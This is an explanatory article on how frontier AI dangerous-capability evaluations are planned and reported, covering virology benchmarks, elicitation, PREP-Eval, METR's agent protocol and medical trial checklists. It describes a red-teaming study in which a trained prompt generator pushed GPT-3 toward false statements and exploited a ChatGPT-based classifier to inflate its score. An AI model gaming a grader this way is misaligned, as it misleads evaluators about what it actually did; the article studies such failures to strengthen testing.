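# Protocol and reporting standards for frontier AI capability and safety evaluations

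## What are frontier model evaluations, protocols and reporting standards?

A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It measures what the model can do or how it behaves, to support a claim about it. Some claims are commercial, such as that a model writes better code than its predecessor. Others concern dangers, such as whether the model could carry out AI research without human help, attack computer networks or help somebody build a biological weapon. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test for these dangers before they release a model, and they base the decision to release it partly on the results.

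An evaluation protocol is a document that testers write before a test to set out what they will test, how they will test it, and how they will analyse the results. A reporting standard lists what they must disclose afterwards; it does not measure the test's quality. Clinical medicine has agreed versions of both, but as of December 2026 frontier AI has only several proposals, so each developer largely decides for itself what to fix in advance and what to publish.

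The *Issue Brief* on pre-release testing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes tests of the most a model can do, run before the developer adds safeguards, from tests of what still gets through once the safeguards are on. A capability evaluation is the first kind, and measures what a model can do when well set up, including dangerous things. Safety evaluation is a broader term that also covers how a model tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. For example, a model that knows how to grow a virus but reliably declines to explain it would raise concern in a capability evaluation but do well in a test of its safeguards.

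### One test from start to finish

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model in two configurations. Fable is for the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has fewer. Anthropic announced their successors in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models is more than 200 pages long. A system card, or model card, is a model report, the document a developer publishes with a new model. This system card covers one virology test in only a few lines, but producing those lines required a long series of decisions.

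An evaluation begins with threat modelling, in which developers and outside experts work out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe (Frontier Model Forum, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, 2025). The developer then names the capabilities it would consider unacceptable in a model without safeguards. One of Anthropic's, labelled CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The definition doesn't quantify "significantly", so evaluators have to find something measurable to stand in for it.

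Evaluators cannot give a novice a model and a pathogen and observe the result, so they use substitutes such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The VCT is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks (called items) with a scoring rule. It covers laboratory methods and the diagnosis of failed experiments but excludes explicitly hazardous material. The reasoning behind such a test is that if a lack of practical know-how stops most novices, a model that supplies that know-how removes the obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. Experts have to judge whether the bottleneck is real, and a high score means little if they are wrong.

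Evaluators must also choose which test items to use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a VCT score based on only 107 of the test's 279 items, because Beam's developer left out the 172 that require images. Human experts average 21.1 per cent on those 107 items, compared with the 22.1 per cent that Anthropic gives for the test with images. Beam's developer discloses the omission and warns readers not to treat the result as performance on the whole benchmark. Without that warning, the two companies' VCT scores would look comparable when they are not.

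The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Much of this happens in the harness, the software that runs the model during a test and handles prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. Safety training interferes with elicitation because a model gets no credit for a virology question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores in this area from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a copy of the model without the safeguards against harmful answers. Even that copy occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

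Small losses in elicitation can compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, gives a hypothetical example in which nine features of a test set-up, such as the tools and the reasoning mode, each preserve 95 per cent of what the model can do. Together they preserve about 63 per cent (0.95⁹). At 90 per cent each, the total falls to 39 per cent. Real settings interact and can make up for one another, so these figures do not estimate how far any particular test falls short.

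Then the testers run the benchmark and score it. A run is one pass of a model through a set of items. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so Anthropic averages over repeated trials and gives a confidence interval, a range that expresses the statistical uncertainty. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT. Anthropic had recently updated its implementation of the test to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort, and the update reversed the order of two older models. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, and Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59.

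Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for CB-1, and it is probably right, since every score is more than double the expert average. But the differences would matter to a developer relying on what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, in which a new model can count as safe enough because it scores consistently lower than a model the developer has already judged safe. On this one benchmark, Mythos 5 would pass such a comparison with Opus 5 under the old implementation and fail it under the new one. The gap may be due to chance, which is a good reason to decide beforehand how large a gap counts.

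A score can inform a decision only if there is a threshold to compare it with. Anthropic, for example, flags a VCT result as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221. A rule-out threshold supports a stronger conclusion, because evaluators will treat a capability of concern as absent if the model scores below it.

Two other kinds of automated test accompanied the VCT. The first consisted of two longer tasks about acquiring a pathogen, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the threshold of 0.80. The second required the model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, but even the "low concern" threshold requires all ten. Anthropic doubts that this second test shows whether the designs would work biologically, and intends to drop it.

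The 0.81 is the figure to worry about because it is only 0.01 above the 0.80 mark, and a different snapshot or prompt could easily have put it below. No plausible change of settings would bring the VCT score of 0.58 down to 0.221.

No single score decided the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It had treated earlier, less capable models as if they passed it, so it did the same with Fable 5.1 and released it with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Anthropic had earlier added protections to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* report similarly states that the company applied the safeguards for "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully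 help a novice.

A developer needs an exact test much more when it concludes that a capability is absent than when it assumes, as a precaution, that the capability is present. Anthropic concluded that the capability was absent for the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons and a model that could replace scarce world-class experts. It based this conclusion on weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and a shortage of new ideas, and says the conclusion is somewhat uncertain.

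The last step is writing the model report, and its wording is also a choice. In the executive summary of its card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed findings, it conservatively treats the model as having them, and in the discussion of the automated tests, it writes that the model "may cross" the threshold. Readers' impressions will depend on how far they read. The card is also unclear about which copy of the model Anthropic tested. Anthropic writes in one passage that it ran every evaluation in the section on the final snapshot, but explains two pages later that several scores come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot, so a reader cannot tell from those passages which copy scored the 0.58.

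Anthropic made nearly all of these choices itself, because it ran most of the evaluations in-house. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model it did not develop. METR, a research nonprofit, served as a third-party evaluator of this model's ability to speed up AI research. SecureBio helped to create the VCT, but Anthropic ran it and so chose the snapshot, implementation and threshold.

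### Before the test and after it

A protocol for the virology test would have named the model snapshot, the implementation and the items, set the threshold, and explained how to combine three kinds of test that might disagree. A good report also discloses all of this, but a report alone cannot show when the testers made each choice. A team could try four set-ups, keep the most convenient result and fully describe the set-up that produced it.

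For a dangerous capability, the convenient result is usually a low score. A developer with a model to sell would rather find no such capability, whereas a drug company hopes its trial will find an effect. The easiest way to find nothing is to elicit the capability poorly. Trying several set-ups and reporting the highest score is often sound practice in a capability evaluation, because the aim is to find the model's upper limit. The protocol then has to specify how much effort the testers will make and when they will stop.

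Preregistration means depositing a time-stamped protocol before the testers collect any data, so that others can see later changes. The analysis plan is the part of a protocol that fixes the measures, statistics, sample size and decision rule. A confirmatory test checks a stated claim by a rule that the testers fixed in advance. Testers run an exploratory test to see what they might find, and they may change its design as results come in.

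The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor is itself a preregistered study. The data supported two of its three confirmatory hypotheses, and because the list was public, readers would have noticed if the third had been left out. Much red teaming, in which experts probe a model for weaknesses, is exploratory instead. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts how much help Mythos 5.1 gave them, two rated it about level with a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. Such ratings are useful, but they would make a poor decision rule.

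For frontier AI evaluations, PREP-Eval proposes what a protocol written before the test should contain, and STREAM proposes what a model report should disclose afterward.

### The medical models and where they stop

Medicine has long had the same division of labour. SPIRIT, which dates from 2013, lists what the protocol of a randomised trial must contain, and CONSORT, which dates from 1996, lists what the report of a finished trial must contain. Funders, ethics committees, regulators and journals all rely on trial protocols, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) sets the current minimum at 34 items, including the trial's registration, its outcomes, the reasoning behind its sample size and a plan for announcing amendments. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has 30 items, one of which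 requires authors to report any analysis they had not specified beforehand and give the reason for it. It also cites a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, which found that journals that endorsed CONSORT published fuller reports on 25 of 27 items, although this cannot prove that the endorsement was the cause. Two extensions for trials of AI interventions followed in 2020. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) added 15 items to SPIRIT as SPIRIT-AI, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* added 14 to CONSORT as CONSORT-AI.

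Despite their names, the two extensions do not cover the testing of a general model. Cruz Rivera and colleagues define an AI intervention as a health intervention that relies on an AI component, and they had in mind systems such as programs that read scans. Their items require details of the system's intended use within a clinical pathway, the criteria for admitting participants, and the procedure for handling poor-quality input. A general model has no single intended use, and a test for weapons assistance concerns a use that the model's developer wants to prevent. The virology test had no patients and no treatment to randomize. A few items would transfer easily, such as stating the algorithm's version. None of the 15 covers elicitation, meaning whether the testers switched off the safeguards, which tools they allowed, or how long they let the model think.

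Gringras and Salahshoor likewise write that none of a larger family of medical AI guidelines applies to the most common type of capability evaluation, in which researchers simply try a named model on a task. Their audit suggests that, without a rule, papers often omit basic details. Among the full-text papers they examined that tested reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2 per cent disclosed whether the reasoning was on or off. These were academic papers, not developers' model reports.

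The medical checklists fit uplift studies more closely than they fit other evaluations. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, one group works through steps of a laboratory protocol with a model's help while a control group has only web search, and the difference between the groups estimates what the model adds. This is a controlled trial, so SPIRIT's items on assigning participants, blinding and sample size would apply with little change. Such studies are slow and expensive, and Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. The case for releasing those models then relies more on automated tests like the VCT, which the medical checklists were not designed to cover.

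## Why did researchers call for a science of evaluation?

The medical checklists cover how to plan and report types of study that medical researchers already know how to run. Testers of AI models had no such settled method. In its blog post *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (January 2024), Apollo Research argued that model evaluation ("evals") was still more an art than a science, and that nobody could yet trust its results enough for high-stakes decisions. Apollo is a third-party evaluator, so it was criticising its own field, though it also stood to gain if that field received more funding.

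### Apollo Research's argument

By early 2024, some developers had tied safety decisions to test results in responsible scaling policies, which commit a developer to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Apollo thought laws might also tie safety decisions to test results. A company that could not release a model because of a test result might lose a lot of money and challenge the decision in court, where its lawyers would look for weaknesses in the test.

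Small changes in formatting can change a model's evaluation score. Apollo cites research in which subtle changes to a prompt's format moved the accuracy of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. That is the extreme case, but Anthropic had found that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could shift a score by about 5 points.

Formatting is probably the easier problem, since testers can often train a model on sample questions until it answers in the expected form. It is harder to know whether anyone has found the most a model can do. Apollo gives the example of a contest over MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Google's Gemini Ultra took the record with a new way of combining a model's answers, but OpenAI's GPT-4 still beat it when testers instead drew 32 answers from each model and took the majority vote. Days later, Microsoft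 published another prompting technique that narrowly took the record back for GPT-4, with no new model involved. This matters more for safety than for leaderboards, because a safety team that has concluded a model can't do something may be proved wrong when someone finds a better technique.

Apollo contrasts this with ordinary product testing. Shoemakers bend shoes repeatedly to see when the material wears out, and aircraft makers test materials at different temperatures and humidity levels. Apollo also uses aviation to show how a field matures. At the start of the twentieth century, pioneers mainly tried to stay in the air. Between about 1920 and 1950, governments and industry agreed on basic standards, helped by the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of an international aviation body in 1944. From about 1960, statistical analysis backed the standards and regulators enforced them.

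Apollo considers a field "ready for law" only when its practitioners agree on what a test measures and what should follow from any given result. Practitioners in such a field also know how much of the range of possible inputs a test covers and whether a rerun would give the same answer. They may even be able to offer a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome will happen less than once in 10,000 uses under normal conditions.

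The aircraft comparison is weaker than it looks, however. An engineer has to show that a wing will hold within a known range of loads and temperatures, and the airline then keeps the plane inside that range. To rule out a dangerous capability, an evaluator has to make a claim about every prompt, tool and round of extra training that anybody might try, and nobody can test them all. Showing that a capability is present is much easier, because one successful set-up is enough.

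Apollo's partial answer is to measure the effort it takes to bring out a behaviour. A tester might report, for instance, that the best method known needed 10¹⁰ computing operations to produce the behaviour for the first time. Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it withstands a skilled burglar with tools. Such a rating doesn't account for better methods that nobody has invented yet, but other people can check it.

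The post calls for research more than for rules. Apollo Research wanted public funders, such as the US National Science Foundation and the standards agency NIST, to give grants for work on evaluation methods, and large AI companies to contribute because they would benefit too. It asked researchers and lawmakers to start talking early so that researchers would know what a regulator needs. It also suggested borrowing practices from older disciplines, such as significance tests and the strict "five sigma" rule that physicists sometimes apply before accepting a result. In separate comments to NIST, Apollo asked the agency to standardise the definitions of evaluation, red teaming and benchmarking, because few definitions were widely recognised. The post cites model cards as an example of a voluntary standard, but it does not call for a standard way to report evaluations or mention preregistration.

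### The sciences that already existed

A month later, the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded the initiative and supported its overall message, but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel".

Psychometrics is an obvious example of existing work that AI researchers might reinvent. For more than a century, psychometricians have studied how people's answers on a test relate to traits that nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability. Apollo's post draws on physics and aviation but never mentions psychometrics. Yet psychometricians have a large literature on one of the post's two main open questions, whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity, which they call construct validity.

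They also have mathematics that AI testers can use. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats AI evaluation as a measurement problem and teaches item response theory, a family of models that separate the ability of whoever takes a test from the difficulty of its items. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. Take two AI models with abilities of 2 and 3. On an easy item with a difficulty of −1, they succeed 95 and 98 per cent of the time, which is hard to tell apart. On an item with a difficulty of 2.5, they succeed 38 and 62 per cent of the time. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but only the harder item makes it plain.

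Not every method for measuring human ability will carry over to AI models. A person who can solve hard algebra problems can nearly always do simple sums, but an AI model's abilities can be far more uneven, so a single number for ability may mislead. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a paper on the new field of evals, also argues for a more rigorous science and describes difficulties in applying methods inspired by cognitive science to general-purpose AI.

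### Lessons from drugs, cars and thermometers

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, Hugging Face and several universities, drew on the history of safety testing. They mainly criticised static benchmarks. Developers cite benchmark scores when they release and advertise models, but the scores may reveal little about what happens once people use the models. By December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

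The researchers' first lesson is that a test has to track real-world risks. In medicine, this work continues after a product goes on sale because trials miss some side effects. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems to public databases. Reports to one US database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle, and health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

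Measurements also have to improve, and sometimes people have to change what they measure. Early road-safety campaigns blamed drivers and brought in licences and drink-driving laws. Accidents kept rising, so attention shifted to how well cars protect people in a crash, and European rules later extended that protection to pedestrians and cyclists. Scientists looked for a more reliable liquid for thermometers after getting conflicting readings, and they learned more about temperature itself by calibrating the instruments.

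The last lesson is that evaluation needs funding and enforcement. Weidinger and colleagues credit much of the improvement in American road safety to the agency that grew out of a 1966 law, and cite an estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. That period begins six years before the law, so the agency cannot be responsible for all of them. AI evaluation has also become expensive. Researchers could run the previous generation of benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a large suite of language-model benchmarks, over 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though two companies waived their charges, and took 20,000 hours on high-end chips for the open ones.

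Weidinger and colleagues also note that the original model card template asked developers to break results down by demographic group, which made such testing more common across machine learning. Reporting standards can therefore increase testing, because developers who must report a result may first have to run the test.

Feedback from real use is harder to get for the dangers that frontier developers worry about most. Road-safety researchers had a steady supply of crashes to learn from, but nobody can calibrate a test for help with biological weapons by waiting for attacks. Each refinement to a test can also make new scores no longer comparable with older ones.

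### How an answer format hid a gain

OpenAI and SecureBio got different results when they compared the same two models on the Virology Capabilities Test. In April 2025 OpenAI tested its new model, o3, on an early version of the benchmark, in a format where the model picks a single answer from a list. The model scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to select every correct answer, and when it later tested both models that way, o3 was clearly ahead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) presents both pairs of results as part of a comparison of three developers' reports.

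| Format | o1 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer | 59% | 59% | 40% |
| Select every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 22.1% |

A model can often pick one right answer by guessing or by ruling out the options that look worst. When an item asks for every right answer, the model has to judge each option, and one mistake makes the whole item wrong. Suppose each item has five options and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 81 per cent of options correctly would get 35 per cent of items right (0.81⁵), and one that judges 85 per cent correctly would get 44 per cent right (0.85⁵). A four-point improvement on individual options therefore becomes a nine-point improvement on whole items. In the single-answer format, the same improvement may rarely change which option the model picks.

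Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached saturation, the point at which a test stops registering progress. This can happen even at a score of 59 per cent if, for example, many of the remaining questions are ambiguous. OpenAI's July 2025 report on ChatGPT agent fits this explanation, because the new system again scored no higher than earlier models on what appears to be the same version.

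Besides the difference in format between the table's two rows, OpenAI's early version had a slightly different set of questions, and a different organisation ran the later tests. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole drop from 59 to 44 per cent to the format. Comparing o1 with o3 within each row is safer.

SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* discloses the single-answer format but gives no reason for choosing it and no warning that it might hide differences between models. OpenAI did explain the format of the next test in the card, for which it turned 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic.

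The missing explanation probably did not change the release decision. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk but wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and every model it plotted on the virology test already scored above the human average. The harm would have been greater if OpenAI had cleared o3 because it was no more capable than o1. Still, an outside reader could not tell whether OpenAI chose the format for convenience or to get a flat result. Selective reporting of model variants raises the same doubt.

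These scores are now out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the harder format and recorded 52.0 per cent, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* later recorded about 54 per cent. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 uses an expert baseline of 22.1 per cent instead of 40, which suggests that the company has moved to the harder format, though it labels the test only as multiple choice. Comparing GPT-5.5's 52.0 per cent with o1's 59 per cent without checking the formats would wrongly suggest that models had got worse at virology.

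OpenAI handled a similar problem much better in its ChatGPT agent report. It had replaced its set of hacking challenges with a harder one, on which models scored roughly 30 to 50 per cent lower. It warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with the old ones, and reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set to provide a baseline.

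## What should an evaluation protocol fix before testing begins?

OpenAI could have removed the doubt about o3's virology score if, before testing, it had deposited a plan that named the answer format and gave a reason for it. In *PREP-Eval* (2026), Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer a detailed template for such a plan, which they believe is the first step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations in general. They took its structure from CRISP-DM, a guide from the late 1990s that data-mining teams still use. Data miners mostly analyse existing records, whereas AI evaluators usually have to run experiments to get their data, so PREP-Eval puts more weight than CRISP-DM on the decisions made before collecting data.

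### The six phases of PREP-Eval

A team using PREP-Eval should finish the first three of its six phases before it runs the test. In Phase 1, the team writes down who will use the results and why it is running the evaluation. Carro and colleagues call this purpose the project goal. The team then turns it into something it can measure, called the technical objective. They separate the two because many evaluators start with what to measure and never state why.

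For the virology test, the project goal would be to find out whether a model could significantly help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. The technical objective would be to estimate the model's VCT score precisely enough to compare it with the experts' 0.221. A team could meet that objective and still learn little about the goal. If the plan states both, a reviewer can point out the gap before the team spends money on the test. In the same phase, the team lists its staff, budget, computing power and legal limits, and a fallback for each risk it can foresee.

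In Phase 2, the design phase, the team surveys the available methods, chooses one and justifies the choice. Popularity is not a good enough reason, although Carro and colleagues find that it is the main reason developers give for choosing the benchmarks in their system cards. The team then specifies the analysis, including what the protocol calls the estimator.

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for calculating a best guess at an unknown quantity from a sample. Carro and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the main result of any evaluation, such as an average benchmark score or a model that predicts how a system will do on tasks nobody has tried. The word is useful because every estimate is of a particular quantity. Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 is a good estimate of how often it can answer questions like those in the VCT, but a much poorer estimate of how far it would help a novice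 in a laboratory. A confidence interval calculated for its accuracy on such questions does not apply to its effect on the novice's work.

The idea is harder to apply to red teaming. Carro and colleagues want red teamers to estimate risk from the probability and impact of the problems they find, instead of finding as many problems as possible. But red teamers look for failures deliberately, so even if they find 40 in a week, they still don't know how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

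In phase 3 the team writes a project plan with stages, a timeline and expected outputs, circulates it for comment and registers it. In phase 4 the team collects data. It sets up the experiment, prepares any human or automated graders and runs a pilot if it wants one, then does the full run and cleans the data. In phase 5 the team explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks whether the assumptions behind its statistics hold. In phase 6 the team draws conclusions. It compares its findings with the success criteria from phase 1, records what went wrong in the process, decides what to do next and completes the registration.

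### Two registrations and the changes between them

The protocol has two registration points, which Carro and colleagues call the desirable minimum. At step 3.2, the team removes sensitive details from everything it has written so far and deposits it in a time-stamped repository, public or private. At step 6.4, it adds the final report and explains every departure from the plan, so anyone with access to both can compare the report with the earlier deposit.

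A time stamp alone does not stop a team from running the test first and registering the "plan" afterwards. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues rely on feedback from an oversight body or review committee. If reviewers can require even small changes to the plan, a team that has already collected its data will struggle to make them.

They consider deviations acceptable as long as the team explains them clearly, because registration is meant to show which decisions came first, not to forbid new ones. That is reasonable for research but lenient for a test that might clear a dangerous model. Phase 5 lets a team revise its analysis plan after a first look at the data, and even decide then which data points to leave out. A tester could notice that the model did well on ten questions, decide that those questions were ambiguous, and drop them. The final report would disclose the decision, but the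 score would still be lower than under the original plan. The reporting format proposed in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a stricter entry, in which evaluators state beforehand which deviations they will allow.

Pilots come after step 3.2, so a team that learns anything from its pilot has to start the main test with a deviation from the registered protocol. It would be cleaner to run the pilot first, on data that the main test will not use, and then register.

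PREP-Eval also largely leaves out rules for acting on a result. Its success criteria test whether the evaluation worked, for example whether the confidence intervals are narrow enough. Carro and colleagues do not explain in detail how to use the results to decide whether to deploy a model, since the acceptable error rate depends on how the model will be used. A developer could therefore complete every step and still set the threshold for an unacceptable score after seeing the result.

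### A worked case: false statements from GPT-3

The appendix applies the protocol to six cases. The first is a 2023 study in which Casper and colleagues looked for prompts that would make OpenAI's GPT-3 produce false statements. Carro and colleagues fill in all six phases for this study.

The project aimed to determine how vulnerable GPT-3 was to such prompts. To succeed, the team had to find meaningful, varied prompts that worked across a range of subjects. The resulting statements had to be obviously false, so that hard questions the model merely got wrong would not count. The technical objective was to build an automatic prompt generator that raised the share of false completions from the normal rate of about 30 per cent to more than 70 per cent. The team had at least two human labels for each of 20,000 statements and could use ChatGPT as an alternative labeller. One risk in the reconstructed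 plan is that the most effective prompts might be very similar to one another.

The researchers collected a varied sample of GPT-3's statements, which labellers sorted as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers then trained classifiers on those labels to recognise falsehoods. They trained another model to write prompts, rewarding it when the classifiers judged GPT-3's completions false and when the prompts differed from one another. The estimator was the percentage of false completions from 100 generated prompts, which they compared with the percentage from 100 ordinary prompts.

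With human labels, the figure rose from 30 to 74 per cent, above the 70 per cent target. But the project goal had also called for a range of subjects, and the prompts were mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama. When the researchers removed the reward for variety, 61 of 100 prompts were identical. Carro and colleagues conclude that the study met its numerical target but left doubts about diversity, for which it had no agreed measure. If the plan had included only the numerical target, the result would have looked like a clear success.

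Even the numerical success is uncertain. If the 100 prompts were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 74 per cent would run from about 65 to 82 per cent, so the true rate could easily be below 70 per cent. Prompts on so few subjects are not really independent, so the uncertainty is larger. Carro and colleagues point out that the original paper gives no interval.

The version with ChatGPT's labels is more worrying. The measured rate of falsehood rose from 17 to 76 per cent, a better score than with human labels. Yet the completions had no apparent tendency to be false, and many were toxic or looked like scraps of computer code. The prompt generator had found inputs that led the classifiers to misjudge the completions. A decision rule requiring only a score above 70 per cent would have passed this version, so a protocol needs to fix who or what judges the answers and require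 someone to read a sample of them.

### What the six cases leave untested

Casper and colleagues did not register a plan. Carro and colleagues reconstructed one from the finished paper, with a 70 per cent target just below the 74 per cent result, so a reader can't tell whether anybody would have chosen 70 before seeing the data. The same problem affects four other cases, on fairness between AI agents, a customer-service assistant, an automated red-teaming method, and prompts that improve mathematical reasoning. None of those studies was publicly registered either, and several of the timelines in the appendix are guesses.

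These five cases show that the protocol works as an audit checklist, since filling it in exposed missing confidence intervals and unexplained choices. They cannot show whether a team can write a good plan without knowing the results, or how much of the plan would stay the same after a pilot. They also don't indicate how much work the paperwork takes. None of the six is a developer's test of a new frontier model for a dangerous capability.

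The sixth case is hypothetical, so nobody knew its outcome. A public authority has three staff, 18 weeks and $100,000 to choose between two face-recognition systems for airports and stations. It plans to register in the first weeks and ask the police, civil rights organisations and other experts for comments. Those comments could help correct the plan's arithmetic. Taking one snapshot a second from 1,000 hours of video produces 3.6 million snapshots, but the plan gives 360,000. The plan also requires an error below 1 per cent for every combination of gender, age and race, with only ten faces in each of the 150 combinations. Ten people are too few to establish a group's error rate to within 1 per cent, even with thousands of snapshots of them. The technical objectives include lighting and movement, but the planned analysis omits both.

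These problems show that a team can complete the form and still have a plan that won't work. A careful reviewer would probably catch all of them in an afternoon, which is a good reason to ask for comments before the test.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered a test plan before the models they meant to test existed. They did this to limit p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. They first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, the configurations, the thresholds, the rules for excluding answers and a rule for which future models would count. Six later models qualified, and the researchers tested them under the registered plan. A developer could do the same by registering its tests before it finishes training a model, when there is no score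 to look at yet.

### Deciding how hard to try

PREP-Eval's checklists don't cover how much effort testers must put into elicitation. Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they doubt it can cover everything a large developer does for a frontier model. METR's protocol is more useful here.

METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. It addresses the danger that an agent could do serious harm with no human doing the difficult parts. Testers first improve the agent on a set of development tasks, using extra training and better prompts and software. Then they run it on separate test tasks, score the runs and combine the scores. METR wanted a small team to be able to do this in about a month for a few million dollars.

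The protocol sets two minimum requirements for effort. The agent's computing budget for each task must be at least twice what it would cost to have a human do the same work. The testers must also ask whether another team could quickly and predictably get a better result on the test tasks, a judgement that an outside evaluator can challenge. METR regards a month of work without large gains as moderately good evidence that nobody else will easily find large gains, though the team may have missed an easy trick.

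METR also gives an exact formula for the main result. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a human, with level 0 covering 1 to 4 minutes and each further level covering times four times as long. The testers average the agent's success rate within each level and add up the averages to get L. They then convert L into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

If an agent succeeds on every task in level 0, 94 per cent in level 1, 80 per cent in level 2, 50 per cent in level 3, 10 per cent in level 4 and none above that, L is 3.34 and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. Another of METR's examples gives a horizon of 2.8 hours, but METR warns testers not to trust that figure because the agent fails many easy tasks yet completes some month-long ones, which suggests a fault in the test. Including this warning in the protocol is useful because a team that notices odd results only after testing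 may investigate just the ones it dislikes.

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to be below it. Otherwise the testers must either run all the tasks again, with a statistical correction for having looked more than once, or treat the model as above the threshold, so uncertainty counts against release. However, repeated runs reduce only the uncertainty from the model's own randomness. They do not make up for a shortage of tasks, and METR notes that the top two levels contain only one or two tasks.

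METR did not feel it could defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one very cautious rule, that a model with a horizon under an hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe through autonomous action. Today's frontier models are far past an hour, so they no longer qualify as low-risk under that rule, though the method for applying a threshold is still useful.

METR also points out that when a model crosses a threshold, the sensible response is often to pause and build a better test, but the developer will be under pressure to build one that the model passes. PREP-Eval's approach to deviations does not solve this problem, because disclosing the change does not remove the pressure. METR suggests that independent experts examine the new test and its results.

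### Separate questions for tuning and scoring

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote a checklist called *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Under the protocol, researchers should choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot, and keep test data out of the data they use for tuning. They should report both failures and successes, so that colleagues do not repeat unsuccessful work.

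A plan needs specific numbers to apply the rule on leakage. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, gives some and refers readers to the UK protocol for more detail. The guide recommends that evaluators explore with two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the items, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. They should not look at that last set while tuning.

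On the VCT's 279 items, this would leave only about 56 to 84 for the final score. With 56 items and a score near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full test. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more than the share. For a benchmark this small, it would make more sense to tune on other virology questions and save nearly all of the VCT for the final score.

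The network also describes preregistration as best practice. In its version, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start work on the model. This could suit a third-party evaluator that gets a new model shortly before release, because most of the writing is done before the model arrives. Carro and colleagues warn against using PREP-Eval on very short timelines, but they note that the UK institute has reported using preregistration to speed up its evaluations.

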